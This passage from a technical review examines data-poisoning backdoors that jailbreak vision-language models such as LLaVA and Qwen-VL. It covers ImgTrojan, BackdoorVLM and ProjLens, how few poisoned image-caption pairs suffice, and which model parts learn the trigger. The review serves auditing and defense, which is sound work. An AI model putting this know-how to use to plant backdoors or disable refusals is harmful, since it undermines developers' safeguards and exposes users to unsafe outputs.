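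*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the success rate of one attack on a 7-billion-parameter text model ranged from 6 to 88 percent depending on the judge. The judge also guided the attack in each run, so the range reflects different attacks as well as different scoring. ImgTrojan uses no judge during training, so the choice of judge does not change its attack. *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests spread over several turns, is a closer comparison because ImgTrojan uses two turns. In *MultiBreak*, the success rates given by two recent judges differed by about 30 percent for each of two models.

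Subtracting a baseline cancels a judge's errors only if they are equally common in both conditions. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to an answer, such as to its style, could increase the share of harmful answers that a judge missed, by up to 24 percentage points. Both ImgTrojan prompts ask for a role-played style, so ChatGPT may make different errors on replies to them than on replies to plain requests.

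The text supplied to the judge also affects its scores. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt attacks, describes a widely used classifier whose scores for one attack's saved outputs changed by 71 to 87 points, depending only on whether it received the original harmful request or the attacker's reworded version. In a two-turn attack, a tester has to decide whether to show the judge the harmful request alone or the jailbreak prompt as well.

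Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they count as harmful, publish the judge's instructions, version and cutoff, and check the judge on a small sample labeled by people. The cutoff alone can greatly change the measured success rate. On the same ratings from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 percent when counting every answer rated 3 or higher, but 1.3 percent when counting only those rated 5.

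Tao and colleagues meet part of this standard. They name gpt-3.5-turbo as the judge and describe its guideline. But they say an attack succeeds when the model gives a valid response to a harmful request, while under the guideline, the judge decides whether a text is safe or harmful. The judge could label a menacing but useless reply harmful, even though it isn't a valid response.

### Scoring by the opening words

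*BackdoorVLM* scores its jailbreak results by how each reply opens, without using a classifier. In its training data, every compliant answer opens with the same affirmative phrase and every refusal with the same apology. Checking for these openings takes little compute and is repeatable. It reliably shows whether the model learned to switch openings when the trigger image appears, but not whether the rest of the answer contains anything harmful.

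*SoK* criticizes such checks for measuring format. They can count a harmless reply as a success because it contains no refusal, and miss a harmful reply that begins with a warning. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared a rule-based judge with three language models and found low agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.071 to 0.126. Like alpha, kappa corrects for chance. The method did less badly in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, where matching refusal phrases missed only 7 of the 48 labeled successes, though it also counted 27 replies that were not labeled as successes.

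The problem is more serious in *BackdoorVLM* because fine-tuning taught the poisoned models the phrases used for scoring. The untuned models' rates of 35.6 and 7.5 percent partly reflect how they usually begin a reply, so subtracting them from the poisoned models' rates of nearly 100 percent does not give a reliable estimate of added harm.

### Whether the model still works normally

A backdoor is harder to notice if the model remains useful. Tao and colleagues had each model describe unpoisoned images and compared its descriptions with the original captions using two metrics, BLEU and CIDEr. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in a description also occur in the reference caption, and penalizes descriptions that are too short. CIDEr also compares word sequences but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset. They also tested the models on 1,000 questions from VQAv2,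 a visual question-answering test that scores short answers against those of human annotators.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | BLEU | CIDEr | VQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 1.87 | 4.59 | 48.3 |
| Clean-tuned control | 6.81 | 6.91 | 43.9 |
| Poisoned with 1 image, reversal prompt | 6.64 | 7.72 | 44.4 |
| Poisoned with 92 images, reversal prompt | 6.77 | 7.13 | 44.6 |

The control is the right comparison for the poisoned models because it was also fine-tuned, but without any poison. Both the control and the poisoned models seem much better than the untuned model at describing pictures and somewhat worse at answering questions. Fine-tuning probably raised the caption scores by teaching the models to write like GPT-4V, which wrote the reference captions. With 1,000 questions, each VQA score has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so the small differences between the fine-tuned models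 mean little.

Caption scores moved even further in *BackdoorVLM*. Qwen2.5-VL's CIDEr score rose from 37.6 to 136.7 after fine-tuning with the jailbreak data and the trigger image, while its VQA score fell from 83.1 to 81.7. *BackdoorVLM* warns that CIDEr can shift with the format and style of the replies. It is also unclear whether the poison caused the small VQA loss, because the study has no control model fine-tuned on clean data. Scores from the two studies are not comparable. The untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 76.7 on VQAv2 in *BackdoorVLM* and 48.3 in *ImgTrojan*, a gap far too large to come from the choice of questions alone.

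Tao and colleagues also use the caption scores to look for leaks, meaning ordinary images that make the model write out the jailbreak prompt. An average score can easily miss rare leaks. If 10 of the 1,023 test images produced the prompt, the BLEU score might fall by about 1 percent, from 6.77 to 6.70, which is less than the difference between the two poisoned models in the table. Searching the descriptions for the prompt's wording would find every exact copy. None of these checks includes a harmful request, so a model could pass them all after losing its refusals for every image.

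## How few poisoned pairs are enough

For each jailbreak prompt, Tao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on four versions of a 9,198-image dataset, with 92, 9, 5 or 1 of the images poisoned. One poisoned image seems to have been enough for the reversal prompt, but nine were too few for the fiction prompt.

### The counts behind the percentages

The paper's dataset table lists the poison ratios as 0.01, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001 percent. These are fractions mislabeled as percentages, so the true ratios are about a hundred times higher. For example, 92 divided by 9,198 is 0.01, or 1 percent, and 1 divided by 9,198 is 0.00011, or about 0.011 percent.

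The slip matters because 0.0001 percent is one in a million, and LLaVA-1.5's training data holds more than a million pairs. Tao and colleagues cite that size in their introduction, just before saying that one to 100 poisoned images in a large dataset can jailbreak a model. A reader could conclude from the table that they tested one poisoned image in a million, when they tested one in about ten thousand. They list the small dataset among the study's limitations.

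The table below corrects the ratios and gives the success rates for the two-turn attack, as scored by ChatGPT and by Llama Guard.

| Poisoned images (of 9,198) | Poison ratio | Reversal prompt, ChatGPT | Reversal prompt, Llama Guard | Fiction prompt, ChatGPT | Fiction prompt, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1.0% | 83.5% | 44.6% | 28.1% | 23.0% |
| 9 | 0.098% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
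| 5 | 0.054% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 0.011% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For comparison, the clean-tuned control scored 8.8 percent with ChatGPT as the judge. On plain requests, the untuned model scored 21.6 percent with ChatGPT as the judge and 0.9 percent with Llama Guard.

### Does more poison work better?

Tao and colleagues report that the success rate generally falls as the poison ratio falls. For the reversal prompt, ChatGPT's scores follow this pattern, but Llama Guard's rise at every step, from 44.6 percent with 92 images to 80.0 percent with one.

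Most of this conflict comes from the run with 92 images, where the judges differ by 38.9 points. They differ by 1.4 points with nine images and by 5.5 points with five. With one image they differ by 20 points, but that is only one response if the test used five responses per image, as the percentages suggest. On the same assumption, the run with 92 images had about 460 responses, and pooling the three smaller runs gives 64 percent under Llama Guard and about 62 percent under ChatGPT. The judges' scores therefore agree fairly well on how the attack performs with a few images, but conflict on whether 92 images make it stronger or weaker.

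The heavily poisoned model may just be writing more of the menacing but useless text that counts as harmful under ChatGPT's guideline. Until someone reads the replies to check, the reversal prompt gives no good evidence that more poison helps the attack. Below 92 images, the differences between runs are small enough to be chance under either judge.

Results from the fiction prompt do support the claim. With 92 images, both judges put the rate of harmful responses above 20 percent. With fewer images, they put it below 10 percent, no higher than for the clean-tuned control. The evidence that nine images are not enough is also fairly strong. If it comes from 45 responses, none of them harmful, the 95 percent confidence interval for the harmful-response rate runs from 0 to about 8 percent.

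### Does one image suffice?

One image was enough for one of the two prompts, in a single run with probably five replies. The fiction prompt failed under the same conditions, so the result supports only the claim that one image can be enough.

The runs with five and nine images make the single-image result more believable. Each picture in those runs also appears in only one poisoned pair, so the model had to learn the link between each picture and the prompt from that pair. A success rate near 60 percent across nine random pictures suggests that the picture in the smallest run was not unusual. But these runs do not test single pairs in isolation, because the model saw the prompt's wording with nine pictures instead of one and could learn the text more easily. The rate is also an average, so every picture might work some of the time, or five or six might work almost always and the others never.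 Tao and colleagues do not report the results for individual images that an auditor would want in order to tell these cases apart.

A stronger test would repeat the single-image run with perhaps 20 different pictures and several prompts. This would show how often a randomly chosen pair disables safety behavior, which matters more for judging the risk than the success rate of one pair already known to work.

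### Weaker results in two other models

The attack worked less well on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. With nine poisoned images, the ChatGPT scores were 27.3 percent for the reversal prompt and 22.2 percent for the fiction prompt, compared with 10.6 percent for plain requests. The corresponding Llama Guard scores were 8.9, 15.6 and 0 percent.

At the same count, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.4 and 0.0 percent under ChatGPT. The prompt that worked on the smaller model did much worse on the larger one, and the prompt that failed on the smaller model did better. Averaged over the two prompts, the rates are 31 percent for the smaller model and 25 percent for the larger. Tao and colleagues observe that the larger model's results vary less from prompt to prompt, which is true of these four numbers. But each prompt was run only once, and there was no clean-tuned control at this size,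 so the results can't show whether a larger model is harder to poison.

Plain requests to Qwen-VL-Chat succeeded 11.3 percent of the time. At a poison ratio of 1 percent (92 pairs, if the dataset was the same), the fiction prompt raised this to 30.1 percent, a gain of 18.8 points, and the reversal prompt raised it to 23.1 percent, a gain of 11.8 points. The paper instead reports a gain of about 20 percent.

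The researchers used only requests that the typed prompt always unlocked, so the planted prompt would probably do worse on an ordinary list. This choice also makes planted and typed prompts easier to compare. In Qwen-VL-Chat, the planted fiction prompt was 30 percent as effective as the typed one, compared with 41 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B. By this measure, the fiction prompt was only slightly less effective in Qwen-VL-Chat than in LLaVA. The reversal prompt's effectiveness fell far more, since in LLaVA it had worked better planted than typed.

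### One trigger image in 200 examples

The direct design in *BackdoorVLM* used one trigger image in about 200 examples, alongside 20,000 clean ones. Its success rates were much higher, at 99.7 percent on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 100 percent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as judged by the opening words of each reply.

This attack and the smallest ImgTrojan run both use one poisoned image, but they differ in how many training examples the attacker must poison. In the ImgTrojan run, the image appears in one pair, which the model sees four times per pass. In *BackdoorVLM*, it appears in 200 examples, so the model sees it with a compliant answer about 400 times over two training passes. The near-perfect rates in *BackdoorVLM* are therefore not evidence that a single pair is enough.

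Attacks with the same poison ratio can also have opposite designs. At 1 percent, Tao and colleagues planted 92 trigger images with one pair each, while the benchmark used one trigger image with 200 examples. Adding a pair to the first design gives the attacker another picture that may work, whereas adding an example to the second makes the same picture more reliable over a wider range of requests. A report of contamination should therefore state the number of distinct trigger images, the number of poisoned examples and the size of the whole dataset.

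Two hundred examples worked better for some behaviors than for others. When the developers used the same kind of trigger to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe a famous portrait whatever the user asked, they succeeded 79.1 percent of the time. Making it refuse ordinary requests worked 94.9 percent of the time. The number of examples an attacker needs depends on what the model has to learn.

### Why a whole picture is easier to learn than a patch

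Besides the small noise patch, *BackdoorVLM* tested two triggers that cover the whole image. One is a cartoon character blended in at 20 percent strength, and the other is a faint wave pattern. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered when the trigger is present and, after the slash, when it is absent.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 200 examples (1%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 200 examples (1%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 1,000 examples (5%) |
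|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.7 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | not tested |
| Blended character | 95.4 / 0.0 | 69.0 / 5.6 | 96.4 / 0.0 |
| Noise patch | 32.3 / 26.1 | 37.2 / 15.4 | 99.7 / 0.3 |
| Wave pattern | 31.0 / 28.2 | 34.6 / 13.3 | 66.1 / 16.3 |

LLaVA barely learned the patch when 1 percent of the training pairs were poisoned, but at 5 percent the patch worked almost every time (another of the benchmark's runs at 5 percent gave 97.1 percent success). More passes over the same data also helped, because the model can learn a small trigger but needs to see it more often. With the ratio kept at 1 percent and training run for up to five passes, the patch's success rate rose quickly in the first few.

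The geometry supports the developers' suggestion that large triggers are easier to learn. On a picture scaled to LLaVA's input size, the 30-by-30-pixel patch covers 0.8 percent of the area and usually touches 9 of the 576 squares that the encoder turns into vectors. The language model would have to learn that whether to comply depends on these few vectors and not on the hundreds of irrelevant ones. When the trigger is the whole picture, all 576 vectors carry the signal.

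*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that larger patches succeed more often. It tested TrojVLM, an attack in which the attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data, and found that patches 5 and 10 pixels wide succeeded less often than larger ones. A patch 20 pixels wide worked well while covering less than 0.8 percent of the picture, so an attacker with more control can overcome the disadvantage of a small patch.

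Area can't be the whole explanation, because the wave pattern covers every pixel and did as badly as the patch at 1 percent. The developers suggest that the models are robust to such patterns. The blended character also covers every pixel, and it worked well on LLaVA and moderately on Qwen2.5-VL. The encoder learned to match pictures with captions, so it probably represents a recognizable character much more distinctly than a faint wave. An ordinary photograph used as a trigger also fills the frame and shows something the encoder can represent. The photograph is the same every time, while the blended character appears over a new background each time, which may be why the character worked less well on Qwen2.5-VL.

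An auditor should not use the patch results to estimate how much poison a whole-image trigger needs. Based on those results, 200 poisoned examples in 20,000 would seem too few, but 200 examples with a whole picture as the trigger gave near-perfect success.

### Whether the count or the ratio matters

None of these experiments can separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their proportion in the training data. Tao and colleagues always trained on 9,198 images, and *BackdoorVLM* always used 20,000 clean examples, so changing the number of poisoned examples also changed their proportion. Separating the two effects requires keeping the poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data.

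There is a simple reason to expect the count to matter more. In each training step, the software draws a batch of B examples and changes the weights θ by

Δθ = −(η / B) × Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θ),

where η is the learning rate, Lᵢ is the loss on example i, and ∇Lᵢ is its gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A poisoned example contributes −(η/B) × ∇L to the step in which it appears. The size of the dataset is not in this expression. (Common optimizers rescale the step, but not by the size of the dataset.) A hundred times as much clean data leaves the number of poisoned contributions per pass unchanged. It does add many steps on other examples, which weaken the planted behavior only if they push the weights against it. Captions of other pictures carry little information about what the model should write for the trigger image, so they may do little to undo the link.

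Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct test, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained text-only models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for compute-efficient training. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They trained each of these eight setups with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

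Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smallest.

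In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison ratios from 0.1 to 5 percent and a trigger that switched its output from English to German. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. When a batch contained many of them, the attack required more in total. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of updates that include poisoned examples, which would fit the formula above.

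Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to visual instruction tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions but answer them when a three-word phrase followed the question. For every poisoned example, they added one harmful question without the phrase, paired with a refusal, much as *BackdoorVLM* does with its trigger image. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate. GPT-3.5-turbo, trained through OpenAI's public interface, showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. When they instead taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80 percent success rate, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

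For the Llama experiments, the researchers fitted a formula to the success rate, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

Solving it for β gives

β = ln[ln n / ln(0.86 / success rate)] / (−ln 0.86).

To reach a 50 percent success rate, an attacker would need about 19 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 and about 21 in a dataset of a million. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest dataset tested had about 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas fit almost as well and that small changes in the data can produce a different formula, so the slow growth is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

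The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends partly on the learning rate. In a test with 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at a high learning rate and 90 at one sixteenth of that rate. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data.

Later work on text models mostly agrees. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which makes the model misbehave more broadly. When the researchers put a trigger in the poisoned examples and added clean data without it, the misbehavior disappeared on prompts without the trigger but stayed the same or grew slightly stronger on prompts with it. Diluting the poisoned data therefore hid the problem from ordinary tests without removing it. But 6,000 is a large number of poisoned examples, so this experiment doesn't show how few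 would be enough.

The ratio may still be the better measure of general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models poison as a fraction of the data and finds that performance on clean text worsens as that fraction grows, by an amount that depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed. Training on clean text constantly corrects this general loss of quality, but it rarely corrects a backdoor because clean text seldom contains the trigger.

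Souly and colleagues tested only text models. Their figure of 250 documents is for a gibberish backdoor planted during pretraining. They could not measure harmful compliance at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue harmful text anyway. The figure therefore does not show how many image–caption pairs would disable a vision-language model's refusals. Their finding that a small ratio of poisoned data is no reassurance does carry over, at least as a working assumption. In a dataset of a million pairs, 0.1 percent is 1,000 pairs, five times the number of compliant examples in *BackdoorVLM*.

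### Newer and larger vision-language models

Experiments show that newer and larger models also learn image triggers. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) covers Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Before any defense, three kinds of image trigger succeeded 100 percent of the time at every size. The planted behavior was a wrong answer to a visual question, so the experiments don't directly measure the effect on refusals. However, they make it unlikely that having 32 billion parameters protects a model from image triggers in general.

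Poisoning has had similar results in text models, with less poisoned data. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples (1 percent of the training set) planted a bias in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The mean success rate was 38.8 percent, and for 11 of the 12 models the rate exceeded 70 percent in at least one setup. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

Most of the new image experiments use far more poisoned data than Tao and colleagues did, because they were designed to answer other questions. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests a defense on models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, that were fine-tuned on 3,000 examples. The researchers poisoned 10 percent of the examples (about 300) by default and more where the attack was too weak. *Under the Skin* (2026) includes a jailbreak backdoor in vision-language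 models, but the researchers planted it through text and say they did not try to minimize the number of poisoned examples.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, used somewhat fewer poisoned pairs. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3-VL, among others, on 3,500 captioned images, of which 80 or 400 were poisoned (about 2 or 11 percent). Each poisoned image had a small second picture in its corner and a caption that described only the small picture. The models learned this as a general rule and applied it to small pictures not in the training data. Learning a general rule is harder than memorizing one image, which may explain why the attack took dozens of pairs. The attack controls captions but does not affect refusals.

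The experiment with the largest dataset is in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), whose attack makes a model reveal private training examples. The researchers used 200,000 training examples and added 100 poisoned ones for each example they wanted to extract. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other models, the extraction rate rose from 1–7 percent to 98 percent. The poison for each target was only 0.05 percent of the data, but with 100 targets there were 10,000 poisoned examples in total. This suggests that a hundred examples can have a strong effect in a dataset 20 times the size of ImgTrojan's.

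Adding more poisoned pairs eventually stops raising an attack's success rate. *Phantasia* (2026) reports that tripling the poisoned examples from 1,000 to 3,000 moved the success rate of its image backdoor from 73.07 to 73.27 percent. The range of interest to an auditor is much lower, between one pair and a few hundred. The main evidence on unsafe answers in that range still comes from LLaVA-1.5 and from two Qwen models that newer versions have replaced.

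### One pair among a million

One poisoned pair in a dataset of a million would work only if it reached training intact, despite any filtering or rewriting of captions, and the model learned the prompt from very few exposures. In ImgTrojan, each pair supplied four examples per pass through the data. A developer who matches each caption with one request for a description and trains for a single pass would show the model the poisoned pair once.

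The model would then have to retain the link through the rest of training. With 128 examples per batch, as in *BackdoorVLM*, a pass over ImgTrojan's data takes about 290 updates, and a pass over a million examples takes about 7,800. In the larger pass, an early pair is followed by thousands of updates and a late one by fewer, but many training schedules lower the learning rate toward the end, so a late pair also has less effect. In Souly and colleagues' text models, poison placed at the end of training worked much worse with a falling learning rate than with a constant one.

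Finally, the prompt would still have to work on the finished model. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on some 9,000 captions was enough to change how it responded to typed jailbreak prompts. In one case, the success rate fell from 69 percent to 12 percent. Nobody can predict from those runs what training on a million examples of question answering and conversation would do.

The findings on count and ratio help the attacker less here, because an almost constant requirement is reassuring only to an attacker who can insert more poisoned examples than the attack needs. An increase from 19 examples to 21 hardly matters to an attacker who can insert 25. But if the requirement for a single image grows from one pair to two, an attack with one pair fails.

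The Llama formula, extrapolated to one poisoned example in a dataset of ImgTrojan's size, predicts a success rate of about 0.03 percent, whereas ImgTrojan's single image achieved 60 percent or more. This is probably because the Llama model had to learn to comply with many kinds of harmful questions when it saw the phrase, while LLaVA only had to memorize a caption. The jailbreak prompt in that caption could already get harmful answers from LLaVA. The best argument that a single pair might still work in a much larger dataset is that memorizing one caption for one image is fairly easy.

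Researchers could test most of this without building a harmful model. They could take LLaVA-1.5's full training data, replace the captions of 100 pictures with 100 different harmless sentences, and train once. They would then ask the model to describe each picture and count how many of the planted sentences it reproduces. Because each sentence occurs only once, each picture separately tests whether the model learns one altered pair among a million. If the model reproduced none of the sentences, a single planted prompt would be very unlikely to work at that scale. If it reproduced many, researchers would still need to test whether the finished model obeys a jailbreak prompt that it has written itself.

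## Where in the model the link between image and unsafe answer is stored

If a model writes out a jailbreak prompt whenever it sees one particular photograph, some of its weights must link the photograph to the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5, those weights could be in the vision encoder, the projector or the language model. Knowing which would help an auditor decide what to inspect or replace. Experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version have given conflicting results about the projector. Tao and colleagues trained only the projector on poisoned data and saw almost no effect. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of backdoors inside the projector, reports a jailbreak success rate of 82 percent after training the projector.

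### Training one part at a time

Both results come from freezing every part of the model except one, fine-tuning that part on poisoned data, and running the attack. If the attack works, the trained part can store the link by itself. If it fails, that part did not learn the link from this data with these settings, but it might with more poison or a higher learning rate.

Neither outcome shows where the link is stored after ordinary training. Visual instruction tuning updates the projector and the language model together, so each may store part of the link. Researchers could test this by restoring one part to its original weights and checking whether the trigger image still produces the unsafe answer. None of the studies discussed here ran this test on a normally trained model.

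Tao and colleagues poisoned 92 of 9,198 images (1 percent) and trained either the projector or four of the language model's 32 layers. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent. ChatGPT presumably judged every row, since the bottom row matches the scores it gave in the main experiment.

| Part trained | Fiction prompt, two turns | Reversal prompt, two turns | Fiction prompt, one turn | Reversal prompt, one turn |
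|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector only | 8.8 | 22.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First four layers | 14.3 | 44.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Middle four layers | 62.7 | 65.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Last four layers | 31.6 | 44.9 | 15.6 | 17.1 |
| Projector and all layers | 28.1 | 83.5 | 0.4 | 20.3 |

The two-turn rates for the projector are no higher than the baselines. The clean-tuned control also scored 8.8 percent, and the untuned model answered 21.6 percent of plain harmful requests. But training did raise the model's BLEU score against the original captions from 1.87 to more than 6, so the projector had learned to make the model write descriptions in the style of the training data.

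We can also estimate how often this model recalled the planted prompt. Because its language model stayed frozen, it should respond to each jailbreak prompt about as the untuned model does. The untuned model complied 69.2 percent of the time with the typed fiction prompt and 48.6 percent with the reversal prompt. The attack's 8.8 percent success rate with the fiction prompt therefore implies that the model recalled that prompt in at most 13 percent of conversations. For the reversal prompt, the upper limit is 46 percent, but the estimate falls to about 3 percent if the model also answered 21.6 percent of requests without recalling anything. These estimates assume that a prompt works as well in the model's own reply as in the user's message.

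With the fiction prompt, training only the four middle layers worked more than twice as well as training every layer, even though full training included those four. This is probably because the success rate depends on whether the model obeys the prompt as well as whether it recalls it. Full training had cut the model's compliance with the typed fiction prompt from 69.2 to 22.4 percent. Training only four layers may have taught the model to recall the prompt while reducing that compliance less. If so, the middle layers' 62.7 percent success rate is weak evidence about where the link forms most readily. Settling this would require counting how often each model wrote out the prompt.

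They conclude that the link most likely sits in the middle of the language model and toward its end. The fiction prompt results give some support for this, since the last four layers did better than the first four, but the reversal prompt results give none, because the first and last layers scored almost the same (44.7 and 44.9 percent). These runs also lack Llama Guard scores, and on the fully trained model the two judges differed by 39 points for the reversal prompt. A safer conclusion is that separate groups of layers can each learn the link, at least for the reversal prompt, and that the projector learned it poorly if at all.

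Every one-turn rate is below the untuned model's 21.6 percent on plain requests. Whichever part of the model was trained, the image had little effect unless the model first wrote out the prompt.

### Backdoors in the projector and the vision encoder

*ProjLens* used a poison ratio of 10 percent but does not report the number of poisoned examples. Its jailbreak trigger is an oil-painting style, which software can apply to any picture. Each poisoned example pairs a restyled picture and a harmful request with a compliant answer that begins with a fixed phrase. An attack counts as successful if the model produces the planted behavior. The success rate was zero for the untuned model and 82 percent for the poisoned model.

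Three other backdoors also worked when the researchers trained only the projector, so freezing the language model does not guarantee protection against a planted behavior. Faint noise over the whole image made the model refuse ordinary questions 91.8 percent of the time. A green patch made it add a fixed sentence to its captions (98.3 percent), and an icon made it describe a different picture (97 percent).

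The jailbreak backdoor lowered the model's score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, from 80.2 to 62.5 percent. It also lowered the score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, from 24.3 to 17.7 percent. The other three backdoors lowered either score by at most 2.4 points, so the claim in *ProjLens* that general ability survives fits them much better than the jailbreak.

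*BackdoorVLM* applies the method to the other two parts, training only the vision encoder in one run and only the language model in another. The trigger was the small noise patch, and about 1,000 examples (5 percent) were poisoned. The jailbreak succeeded 97.1 percent of the time in both runs. Without the patch, the rates were 0.6 percent for the vision encoder and 0.4 percent for the language model. These scores, too, are based only on the opening words of each reply. The benchmark includes no run in which only the projector was trained.

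For other behaviors, the choice of which part to train made a large difference. Training the encoder alone made the model describe an attacker's chosen picture 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 45.7 percent for training the language model alone. Training the encoder alone made the model call a car a banana 41.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.0 percent for the language model. Perhaps each part most easily learns a corrupted version of its normal job, which is representing the scene for the encoder and choosing words for the language model. A jailbreak only requires the model to switch between two kinds of reply, and either part can learn to trigger that switch.

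Training on poisoned captions cannot change LLaVA's encoder because the encoder is frozen, but it can when developers train the encoder too, as Aneja and colleagues did.

### Recognizing a picture or detecting a feature

The conflict over the projector may come from what each attack asked it to learn. The projector in LLaVA-1.5 is a two-layer network,

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where x is one of the 576 vectors from the encoder, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are added constants, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The software applies f to each vector separately, so the projector never compares one part of a picture with another.

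An oil-painting style changes nearly every part of a picture in a similar way, so a single adjustment to the projector f could respond to all of those changes. ImgTrojan's 92 photographs share no such feature. The projector would have to respond to the specific contents of each one without responding to the other 9,106 pictures. This looks much harder, though it is possible because the encoder mixes information across the picture before the projector receives it.

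The outputs also differ in difficulty. In ImgTrojan, the projector must make a frozen language model reproduce one particular text word for word. The projector in *ProjLens* must make the model comply, which the model hardly needed to learn, since the untuned LLaVA gave harmless replies to only 25 percent of the test requests. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and no experiment has tested it directly.

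The amount of poison is another possible explanation. The *ProjLens* jailbreak used a poison ratio of 10 percent, ten times ImgTrojan's. The difference in repetition may be even larger, because every poisoned example in the *ProjLens* jailbreak repeated the same style, while each ImgTrojan photograph appeared in only one pair.

However, more poisoned data does not always help the projector learn a backdoor. *ProjLens* describes two failed refusal backdoors, one triggered by a 7-by-7-pixel green patch, which worked 1.5 percent of the time, and the other by a 14-by-14-pixel square of weak noise, which worked 7.65 percent of the time. The researchers say they kept the poison ratio at 10 percent, so these triggers apparently failed because the projector could not detect them.

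In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) used far more poisoned data, 40 percent of the training pairs, and trained only the component between the encoder and the language model. Their trigger is a barely visible pattern spread over the whole image, and it makes the model insert a chosen text into an otherwise normal answer. In a LLaVA model this worked 98.4 percent of the time on one captioning dataset and 54.5 percent on another, a drop they attribute to the second dataset's more varied pictures and captions. Unlike ImgTrojan's attacker, theirs also controls the training procedure.

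*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also plants a backdoor in the connecting component and reports that raising the poisoning rate above 0.1 slowed training. It activates the backdoor with specially optimized inputs, so its results provide little evidence about ordinary photographs.

These results make the shared feature the more likely explanation, but the amount of poison could also explain them. Two runs that train only the projector would distinguish between these explanations. The first would caption 920 unrelated photographs (10 percent) with the same harmless sentence, and the second would use that sentence to caption 92 pictures in an oil-painting style (1 percent). If only the second worked, that would show that the shared feature matters more than the amount of poison.

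### What changes inside a poisoned projector

*ProjLens* also examines how the projector brings about the planted behavior. The analysis begins with the change in each weight matrix, ΔW, which is the matrix after poisoned fine-tuning minus the matrix before it. Singular value decomposition splits this change into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, so that ΔW x = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ.

Each part responds to one input pattern, vᵢ, and adds one direction, uᵢ, to the output. The singular value σᵢ sets the strength of this effect. Keeping only the k strongest parts gives a rank-k approximation of the change.

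In the second layer, the largest singular value was about 2.1 for the jailbreak backdoor and below 1.7 for the others. The strongest component accounted for less than half of the total variance in the jailbreak model and about a fifth in the others. Even a fifth is a strong concentration, because an even spread across the matrix's 4,096 possible components would give each about 0.02 percent. *ProjLens* nevertheless describes these changes as spread out and unremarkable. Judging whether the concentration is suspicious would require comparison with a projector fine-tuned on clean data, but *ProjLens* compares the poisoned projector only with the projector before fine-tuning.

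The researchers then subtracted the strongest parts from the poisoned weights. For the jailbreak model, removing one part from the first layer raised the share of harmless replies from 28.9 to 86.9 percent, while removing one from the second layer raised it only to 37.9 percent. The low starting rate implies that these were replies to triggered images. This is the best evidence that a small portion of the change carries the jailbreak, although it would have been stronger if the researchers had also tested removing a random part of equal strength.

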